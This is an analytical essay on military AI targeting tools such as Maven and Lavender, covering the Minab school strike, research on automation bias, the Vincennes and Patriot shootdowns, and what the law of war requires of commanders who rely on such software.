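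The figure of 1,000 is the number of targets, not missiles, since one target can receive several. It does not show how many of the targets came from Maven, or how many of Maven's proposals people rejected. Planners had prepared the first day's targets in advance, so the average of one target every 86 seconds was not the time available to approve each one.

Anonymous officials told Bloomberg that compiling lists of proposed targets used to take staff hours, but that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes before the attack on Iran. The work includes judging how well each target serves the operation's objectives. The officials' figure does not show how long lawyers and commanders then spent on each target.

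Less is known about the role of Claude, which had powered Maven's language functions. Staff may well have used it during the campaign despite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but this is an inference and does not connect Claude to any particular target.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Sources disagree on the exact toll, but all put the number of children killed above 100. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab announced a final toll of 156 in early April, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Iranian state media gave a higher count of 168 children and 14 adults, according to the US broadcaster KEYT.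 The conflict research group Airwars compiled the names and ages of the dead from public sources, and its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100.

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. A US analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database.

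The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the playground, so either the images were older than that, or people looked at them and did not recognise a school.

In March, The New York Times (2026), Reuters (2026) and The Washington Post (2026) each reported, citing unnamed sources, that outdated targeting data might explain the strike. Investigators submitted their findings to Centcom in April, according to KEYT, but the Pentagon had not published a report by mid-October. The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the elections on 3 November. A Pentagon official said the investigation was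 still under way. The public knows the investigators' findings only through anonymous officials.

Those officials did link AI to the error, saying that some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The site entered Maven with its outdated classification and was among the targets it recommended for the first day. On this account, the error arose because people trusted output based on a classification that had once been correct, not because the software mistook a school for a base.

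Three sources gave CNN a somewhat different account, summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for "expediency", even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a different system from Maven. Staff who dismiss an alert know they are taking a risk, but staff waiting for an alert that the software cannot give may believe that someone or something has already checked.

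Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the company had since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and had already caught some anomalies. If this is true, better software might have saved the school.

Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame, not AI, because people had given Maven outdated data. Air Force Times reports a similar opinion from Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones. He had no inside knowledge, but inferred that the missiles had almost certainly gone to the coordinates they received, and that the main problem was how close the school was to a military site. Later reporting fits his point about the coordinates, but the database had listed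 the school's own site as a military facility, so closeness was not the whole problem.

The Pentagon also had fewer people to catch the mistake. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No team member reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the target.

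In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and concluded that the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission reached the same legal conclusion about another US strike that day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd.

The White House dismissed the findings, and its spokeswoman Anna Kelly said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, Zee News reported. President Trump had told reporters in June, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. In July he said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

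### Why the effect of AI is hard to isolate

In all three wars, software helped people find or hit targets faster, but the result still depended on what they chose to attack and how much they checked. In both Gaza and Iran, people in authority wanted many targets quickly, and reviewers relied on information that could be out of date, for example because a phone had changed hands or a base had become a school. Ukrainian drone pilots, by contrast, can usually see their target until the signal fails.

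Nobody can yet say how many deaths AI caused in these wars, because too much else changed at the same time. Early in the Gaza war, the Israeli army reportedly made every Hamas fighter a target at home, allowed more civilian deaths per strike and adopted Lavender's lists. Before the Minab strike, Centcom had Maven, but it also had a years-old database error, a much smaller civilian-protection team and an order for an overwhelming attack.

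These causes can also multiply each other's effects. In the invented example below, an army attacks every target its staff nominate, and the table shows the maximum number of civilian deaths its rules would permit.

| | Limit of 5 civilian deaths per target | Limit of 15 civilian deaths per target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 nominations, without AI | 500 | 1,500 |
| 400 nominations, with AI | 2,000 | 6,000 |

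AI alone raises the maximum by 1,500 deaths, and the looser limit alone by 1,000. Together they raise it by 5,500, which is 3,000 more than the sum of their separate effects. The Lavender officers described something similar. The army first decided to target tens of thousands of junior militants, then turned to automation because analysts could not investigate so many people individually. The policy would have been much harder to carry out without the software, but the army would have had little use for such a long list if it had not already decided to target junior militants.

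To separate these effects, investigators would need records of many strikes, including who or what proposed each target, what evidence the reviewer saw and for how long, and who died. They would also need similar records for targets that staff found without AI under the same rules. The Pentagon's report on Minab, if it is published, will cover only one strike, so it may explain why nobody noticed the school but cannot show whether Maven makes such mistakes more or less common.

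## Do people check what the machine tells them?

Before the Minab strike, some Centcom staff reportedly relied too much on Maven. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to trust one's own judgement over a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. Either can get people killed in targeting, because a reviewer may approve a false nomination or dismiss a correct warning that a building is a clinic.

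Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they act on a machine's wrong advice, for example by approving a drilling rig as a target because the software labelled it a missile launcher. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. In the anonymous officials' account of Minab, staff made both errors when they accepted a site that Maven recommended and assumed the intelligence was current because Maven had not flagged it.

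Frequent agreement with a machine does not prove bias. A reviewer who approves 95 out of 100 nominated targets may be careless, or the software may be right 95% of the time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance on AI, therefore defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Applying these definitions requires knowing the right answer, and although that is easy in an experiment, it is often impossible in a war.

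### An aircraft test in nine countries

The most relevant experiments use a simple aircraft-identification task. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the task's first large run, a 2022 survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

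After each first answer, an adviser usually offered its own identification, and the participant could keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being in testing. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, so it was right only about half the time, which participants did not know.

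Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, their chance of changing depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer. The chance peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

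This curve measures how much people relied on AI, which is not quite the same as automation bias, because some of those who changed their answers were correcting a mistake. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake, instead of creating one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. But few people were at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

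### The same test at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports how cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did on the test in May 2025. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

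| | Cadets | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer when the adviser had "extensive testing" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

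On both measures of error, the cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the comparison group. One measure gives lower rates, mainly because it seems to count every easier round with AI advice, while the other counts only rounds in which the advice was wrong. The higher estimates also adjust for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Their 95% confidence intervals, roughly 4 to 12% for cadets and 15 to 21% for the others, do not overlap.

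The researchers conclude that cadets' trust in AI better matches its reliability. They suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Cadets knew more about AI and were more doubtful that it is more accurate than people. But in the statistical model, only being a cadet predicted whether someone followed wrong advice, while AI background and attitudes to AI did not.

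Other differences between the groups could account for some of the gap. The cadets attended an American academy and were 72% male, whereas the comparison group came from nine countries and was 43% male. The cadets also took the test three years later, after ChatGPT had made many people familiar with AI's mistakes. The researchers argue that this delay matters little because identifying the aircraft requires no technical knowledge. A comparison with American students surveyed in 2025 would have been more convincing.

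Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the comparison group barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as good judgement, and the description was the only clue the cadets had. But the two kinds of adviser were equally unreliable in this experiment. If an army overstates how thoroughly it has tested its software, the reviewers who take such assurances seriously may be misled the most.

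The paper also reports algorithm aversion in about 45% of the rounds for both groups, which would make it far more common than automation bias, but that figure is probably much too high. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which makes about 524 easier rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered "friendly", received the advice "friendly" and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often cadets rejected correct advice, although the experiment is good evidence that they resisted wrong advice.

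### Time pressure and explanations

The aircraft test cannot show the effect of time pressure alone, because the harder rounds combined less time with a more obscured picture. Participants in the nine-country survey changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in those rounds, possibly because they could see less.

Medical research isolates the effect of time pressure better. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 28 participants used AI advice in pathology, the study of tissue for signs of disease, with and without time pressure. Their average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under pressure, a modest but statistically significant increase. Higher numbers mean that participants moved their estimates further towards the AI's. People with more clinical experience relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using it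 relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that they have checked the AI's advice.

Other researchers treat the effect of time pressure as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence "robust", citing seven studies published between 1993 and 2025. It gave programmers either one hour or four for a task and used the difference to check a new measure of reliance. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, applies the same finding to war, where pressure and stress are common. She warns that a human in the loop may be "ornamental rather than meaningful". None of this research measured targeting staff, so it supports predicting the direction of the effect but not its size.

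Whether people see an AI's recommendation before or after giving their own answer may matter as much as how much time they have. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, reviews earlier experiments and suggests that rushed people tend to stick with whichever came first. Those who had answered first were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they had more time.

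In the aircraft test, people always answered before they received advice, so they had a view of their own to defend. A reviewer who opens a nomination in Maven sees a box and a label from the start, so the West Point results may understate how often reviewers would follow a wrong label, especially when they are in a hurry. Armed forces have a reason to keep showing the label first. In one experiment in the emergency-medicine review, people under time pressure responded faster when they got advice at the start, with similar accuracy.

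*Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment on how people use AI recommendations, found that participants who deliberated longer were better at rejecting wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. A commander who gives reviewers an extra five minutes may therefore prevent some wrongful strikes but also lose some lawful targets.

Explanations do not reliably stop people from accepting wrong advice either. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and members of the public on decisions about teaching. When the AI was wrong and showed only its suggested label, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestion did significantly better on the same questions. Tutors still did better than the public when the AI highlighted the relevant text, but the two groups did not differ significantly when it gave only a written explanation of its reasoning.

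A plausible explanation of a wrong answer can persuade an expert too. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that both simplistic and mentally demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust. It found better results from designs that make people check the output independently. For a target nomination, that would mean checking the original video, because the software's explanation for labelling a lorry as a launcher usually draws on the same analysis as the label.

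Little of this evidence concerns confidence scores, such as a 0.87 displayed next to a label. Participants in the aircraft test learned how thoroughly an adviser had been tested but saw no score for each aircraft. A score could help reviewers spot weak nominations, or it could discourage them from checking strong ones.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The ship carried Aegis, a system for tracking aircraft and directing missiles. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate data on the airliner.

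The cruiser was fighting Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. An operator on the ship queried the airliner's transponder, a device that answers with an identifying code. He received a military code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because his equipment kept querying the area around the airfield unless he adjusted it by hand.

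Another operator then reported several times that the aircraft was descending and speeding up as it approached. The ship's recordings show that it was climbing the whole time, and his own display would have shown this too. The aircraft was at nearly 13,000 feet when the first missile left the ship, but several of the crew remembered 7,800. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed on the reports without checking the display in front of him, and later told investigators, "I had no reason to doubt them."

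Captain William Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he was also directing the fight against the boats. The large screens he relied on could not show altitude in real time. One officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge him, but the crew went on treating the aircraft as an F-14.

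A medical team that assisted the investigation suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure of what is happening reject information that does not fit. In Boyd's terms, the crew's mistaken orientation distorted what they observed. The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that altitude alone had determined the decision to fire, because the aircraft could still have attacked from its true height.

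Kahn and colleagues cite the case as algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its answer. But Crowe wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a human judgement. The crew misread or did not check correct measurements, but they had no correct identification from Aegis to reject.

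The equipment may also have contributed. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history of the shootdown, writes that Rogers asked about the aircraft by its original tracking number, 4474. By then the computer had given the airliner a different number and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards an aircraft carrier far away. The reply that 4474 was descending at 450 knots was true of the jet, but Rogers was asking about the airliner. The official timeline gives this account some support. It shows an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds, when that number belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots.

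The commander of the Sides, a less sophisticated frigate nearby, saw a steady climb and no radar signals typical of an F-14, and correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner. According to Cox, he did not report this because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own. He was the one commander who might have corrected the Vincennes crew when they paid too little attention to the Aegis data, but he trusted the system too much.

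### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft, including a British Tornado, in two incidents during the 2003 Iraq war, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn, citing a British Ministry of Defence accident summary and later research, attribute the incidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for distinguishing friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. By their account, an error in the automated decision aid set off a series of human and machine failures. The established practice of favouring the automated settings contributed to these failures.

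Their brief account doesn't cover how closely each crew checked the classification before firing, but it shows that over-reliance can come from an organisation's habits as well as an individual's psychology. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction about AI. If senior people write procedures telling staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, those senior people are at fault. Training operators to be more sceptical will achieve little if they are ordered to accept the output.

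Closer attention to the machine's data could have saved the airliner, whereas the Patriot crews needed to doubt their equipment's output. A general instruction to trust machines more, or less, would therefore have helped in one case and done harm in the other.

Replacing the crew of the Vincennes with software might not have saved Flight 655. An operator labelled the aircraft "unknown-assumed enemy" soon after take-off, before anyone established what it was. Software that made the same assumption might also have fired on an unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings.

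### From a survey to a targeting cell

A wrong answer in the aircraft test could not kill anyone. Real stakes might make people more careful, as some research on algorithm aversion suggests, or they might make people rely more on the machine. In *Raising the Stakes*, participants facing higher stakes tended to defer more to incorrect AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. It is therefore hard to say whether the West Point error rates overstate or understate those of a real targeting cell.

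The cadets were about 23 years old on average and still in training. Experienced targeting staff know much more about what launchers and depots look like, and the pathology results suggest that experience would make them less dependent on AI. But they may also have used the same system for months and seen it succeed many times. The cadets judged ten aircraft in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. They received no feedback on the ten test rounds, so they could not build trust in the adviser from its record.

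Reliable machines can make people careless. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose one program makes 10 false nominations in every 100, and its reviewers, who expect mistakes, catch 8. A more accurate program makes 5, but its reviewers have stopped looking closely and catch 1. Four false nominations then get past review with the more accurate program, compared with two with the other.

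The aircraft test also measured only errors of commission. Participants had no chance to notice something the adviser had failed to mention, as the staff at Centcom needed to do. They also worked alone, whereas aboard the Vincennes, false reports became more convincing as they passed from one trusted colleague to another.

Records of real reviews could settle some of these questions, but armed forces keep them secret. Basic facts about Gaza are also in dispute. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They believe the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. That would shift attention from reviewers' psychology to the policy on thresholds, although rushed reviews and loose thresholds could easily occur together.

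### Would trained staff do worse without the software?

A supporter of these systems can reply that people also make mistakes without AI, and that trained staff with good tools may make fewer. In the Pentagon data on Maven, human analysts were wrong about 16% of the time. The crew of the Vincennes might not have shot down the airliner if they had followed their instruments more closely. The cadets' low rate of automation bias suggests that future officers will not necessarily accept whatever a machine tells them. Kahn and colleagues see this as initial evidence that trained personnel can use AI safely and effectively.

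The reply is plausible, but the West Point experiment does not test it. The advice was right only half the time, so the results cannot show whether a good tool improves accuracy. The experiment also compared two groups receiving the same advice, whereas the claim is about the same kind of staff with and without software.

A proper test would give experienced targeting staff past cases in which investigators have since established the truth. Some would include a false nomination, and others would lack a warning that the software should have given. The organisers would randomly assign staff to work without the software, with it at the old pace, or with it at the faster pace it allows. They would count the false nominations that staff approved, the protected sites staff missed and the lawful targets staff wrongly rejected.

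The group working at the faster pace is essential because armed forces use the time they save to process more targets. If software halves the share of nominations that staff wrongly approve, but staff process ten times as many nominations, they will wrongly approve five times as many.

Such a test would need only about 180 false nominations in each group to detect a gap as large as the one between the cadets and the comparison group (about 8% against 18%), and more if each person judged several. Armed forces could publish the error rates without naming a target or revealing how the software works.

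## What does the law of war require a human to decide?

A commander who approves a false nomination has not necessarily broken the law. The law of war allows for honest mistakes if the people behind an attack first took certain steps and made certain judgements. Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The treaty predates today's targeting software by decades, and lawyers disagree about how much of the required steps and judgements a commander can leave to a machine.

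### The rules in Additional Protocol I

Under Article 48, armed forces must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A missile launcher meets the first condition by its nature, and a school full of soldiers meets it by its use. In Minab, this test depended on how people used the site in 2026, not on how they had used it when an analyst classified it.

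Article 51 protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", so a civilian who occasionally helps an armed group loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. A score like Lavender's does not show whether they are doing so.

If attackers are unsure whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 of the Protocol requires them to treat that person as one. Article 52 has a narrower rule for objects, covering only those that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If in doubt, attackers must presume that such an object is not being used to support the enemy's military action. A clinic behind a compound wall would qualify, but the lorry with the drilling rig might not, since armies use lorries too.

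Neither article defines doubt as a percentage. Even if the software's scores match its real accuracy, an object labelled a launcher with a score of 0.87 has a 13% chance of being something else. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect their own troops. Other states may hold fire at a lower level of doubt.

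Article 51 sets out the proportionality rule, which prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so whether a strike was lawful under this rule depends on what could reasonably have been foreseen, even if it killed many civilians or nobody at all.

Under the precautions in Article 57, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also, as far as feasible, choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm, and they must not launch a disproportionate attack. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive, someone must cancel or suspend the attack. The article doesn't specify who, so the duty can apply to a pilot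 or drone operator who sees children at the target.

Article 57 also requires that when several military objectives offer a similar advantage, attackers choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least. A list that ranks targets by threat, urgency and confidence can rank a launcher beside a block of flats above one in a field when destroying either would bring a similar advantage. Staff who work down the list may break this rule even if every target on it is correctly identified.

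The phrase "those who plan or decide" covers more people than the commander who gives final approval. A speaker at a roundtable in Sanremo argued that the duty falls on whoever has both the authority and the practical ability to take a precaution (International Institute of Humanitarian Law, 2021). Some states have declared that certain precautions apply only above a particular level of command, but the speaker saw no basis for this limit in the text. On the speaker's reading, an officer who sets the score at which software nominates people could have duties under Article 57 without ever seeing a nomination.

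### States outside the Protocol

The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, so customary law, not the treaty, bound them in the wars in Gaza and Iran. Customary law consists of rules that states follow because they regard them as legally binding, and it applies even to states that have not ratified the treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has compiled a list of customary rules. Blanchard and Bruun cite the list's rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions alongside the treaty articles.

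| Rule | Article of the Protocol | Status for states outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack only military objectives | 48, 52 | Custom |
| Launch no attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm | 51, 57 | Custom |
| Do everything feasible to verify the target | 57 | Custom |
| Cancel or suspend an attack if the target proves to be civilian | 57 | Custom |
| Treat people, and certain objects, as civilian in case of doubt | 50, 52 | Disputed as custom; in the US military's legal manual since 2023 |
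| Review new weapons, means and methods of warfare | 36 | Disputed as custom; the US reviews weapons under its own policy |

The United States long rejected the presumption of civilian status. *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a post on West Point's law blog Articles of War, recounts that the Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to warn that such a presumption might increase the risk to civilians. The manual's reasoning was that fighters could exploit it by hiding among civilians, and defenders would have less reason to keep the two apart. Since July 2023 the manual has required decision-makers to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives.

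The new wording does not specify how strong that information must be, but the same revision added a section on the duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets. According to a commentary in the Articles of War series, decisions about a target must be consistent with that duty as well as made in good faith. A commander who argued that a launcher label was enough would therefore have a weak defence under the manual if nobody had tried to check the label.

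The revision's practical effect is less clear. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*, called the changes significant but confusing to implement. One contributor to the Articles of War series wrote that the presumption already reflected US practice, while another questioned whether it did. The Pentagon can also rewrite its manual without other states' agreement, but it cannot change customary law that way.

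### The reasonable commander

Courts judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a study for Danish defence officials, traces this standard to the trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic at Nuremberg. His troops had devastated northern Norway during their retreat in 1944 because he expected Soviet forces to pursue them. The Soviet forces did not, but the judges acquitted him on this charge because he had honestly judged the destruction necessary from what he knew.

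A later court required more than an honest belief. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. It applied the test of a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" who makes reasonable use of the available information. A commander who could watch the drone video of a target but never opens it may honestly believe the target's label, but has not made reasonable use of the information.

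Commanders have always acted on other people's interpretations and still make the final decision, so software could be treated as just another analyst, an argument Trabucco and Larsen take seriously. But a commander can ask a human analyst why a lorry looks like a launcher. With many AI systems, nobody can trace how the software reached its conclusion or confirm that it worked as intended. The commander then depends much more on how well the software did in tests.

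Relying on a machine's classification is easiest to defend when the software has performed well in similar conditions, nothing suggests it is failing now, and staff have used the available time to check the target against independent evidence. The Protocol doesn't set out these criteria, but they follow from the duty to verify and the Galić test. They lead to different results for three commanders who are each given the lorry with the drilling rig as a proposed target, identified as a missile launcher.

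In the earlier invented example, about 35 of every 100 nominations were false. A commander who knows this can treat the nomination as a reason to examine the lorry, but not as enough reason to destroy it. If five minutes of video would show people queuing with water containers, checking is feasible and the law requires it.

Suppose instead that only one nomination in 100 was false and that cloud has blocked the video. Approval is then easier to defend, provided the tests included cloudy weather and lorries like this one. But someone who approves 1,000 such nominations can expect about ten to be wrong, without knowing which. Courts assess reasonableness attack by attack, and the Protocol does not resolve the problem that each approval may look reasonable even though some wrongful strikes are almost certain.

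Lavender reportedly had a known error rate of 10%, which raises some doubt about every name it produced. Staff could have reduced that doubt by checking people individually. If they confirmed only that a suspected junior militant was male, as the Lavender officers said, it would be very hard to argue that they did everything feasible.

If a commander was never told how often the software is wrong, a court would judge the commander on the information available, as it judged Rendulic. But a reasonably well-informed commander with weeks to prepare would ask about the error rate. A battery commander who receives new software during a battle has less opportunity to ask. If technical staff falsely say that the software passed extensive tests, the commander may be reasonable to believe them, and the question becomes whether those staff should answer for the strike.

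Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about training, testing and risks to meet the legal standard. They also argue that commanders can no longer plead ignorance once errors appear. If analysts find farm machinery in the wreckage of several supposed launchers, the commander has reason to doubt the software and must stop using it, even if superiors have ordered its use.

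A commander who approves 40 nominations together without opening the files is not necessarily acting unlawfully, since a commander may rely on staff who have examined each one. The commander would need to know that the staff had compared each label with the original video and estimated the harm to civilians at each location. If every member of staff assumed that someone else had looked, nobody has verified the lorry. A low error rate would not excuse this, because opening the file was feasible.

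Batch approval is even harder to defend on proportionality. One limit for a class of targets, such as 15 civilian deaths for any junior militant, does not show what advantage an army expects from killing a particular person that day. Such a limit can be lawful as a ceiling above which staff must seek higher approval, but it becomes a problem if they treat every strike below it as proportionate.

### Can a force that chose speed plead lack of time?

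The Protocol does not define "feasible". Britain and several other states have declared that it means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The time available is one of those circumstances, so a commander who has an hour must do more than one who has a minute.

Suppose an army buys software to raise its daily output from 100 targets to 1,000 but keeps the same reviewers, who then have three minutes for each target. A reviewer can truthfully say that no more checking was possible in three minutes. But senior officers created that limit without being forced to by the enemy.

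Those officers could reply that speed has military value. More strikes on the first day of a war may destroy launchers before they fire, and the definition of "feasible" includes military considerations. When the US Department of Defense revised its manual in 2023, it affirmed that the law of war does not prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance", including in high-intensity conflicts. Commanders must still assess the available information in good faith.

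The argument against them starts from the first paragraph of Article 57, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. This duty is broader than checking each target just before a strike. The speaker at Sanremo also described precautions as a continuous obligation on people with the practical ability to take them. Reviewers may be unable to slow down, but a headquarters can usually add reviewers, shorten the target list or postpone strikes that can wait.

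This second argument is stronger when the force's own plan is the only cause of the shortage. If an army could excuse weak verification by ordering more attacks, commanders could reduce their duty to verify whenever they wanted. A force should therefore have to show what it would have lost by delaying. Missing the chance to hit a launcher that was about to fire is a military reason for haste, but missing a daily quota of targets is not. The Protocol does not spell out this test, and governments that value speed may reject it.

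Recent US doctrine gives some support both to the view that militaries choose to fight faster and to the view that their enemies force them to. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision of targeting procedures that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. According to the new text, AI will "increase the tempo of operations", which suggests that the faster pace is at least partly a choice. But the text also cites the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI as reasons why the United States may need fully autonomous systems. If an enemy does attack faster, some of the time pressure comes from outside.

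Even a genuine lack of time relaxes only some of a commander's duties. The word "feasible" qualifies the duties to verify the target and choose a less harmful method, but not the bans on attacking civilians and on disproportionate attacks. If doubt remains, the presumption of civilian status still applies. Haste usually leaves more doubt, so a commander who has no time to find out whether a building is a clinic may have to refrain from attacking it.

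### Emergencies and planned strikes

A unit that must defend itself against an imminent attack has the best case for acting on little information. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes believed he was in this position, and waiting for certainty could have led to his crew's deaths. But Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence", so the Protocol's rules still apply in an emergency. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths.

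It still matters what precautions were possible in the few minutes Rogers had. His air defence adviser could have checked the false reports of a descent against a display in seconds. Other precautions were possible months earlier, such as putting altitude on the large screens or training the crew to check alarming reports. Neither the United States nor Iran had ratified the Protocol, but the case shows why an emergency excuses what a crew did in the final minute more than what the force did beforehand.

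Most nominations in a large air campaign aren't emergencies of this kind. Trabucco and Larsen distinguish deliberate targeting, for targets that planners know and approve in advance, from dynamic targeting, for targets that appear too late for that process. The same legal rules cover both, but what is feasible can be very different.

The strike on Minab was deliberate, and looking at a recent image of the school would have been practicable unless something not yet public prevented it. The pace of the first day is a poor excuse, because planners could have checked the site long beforehand or postponed the strike.

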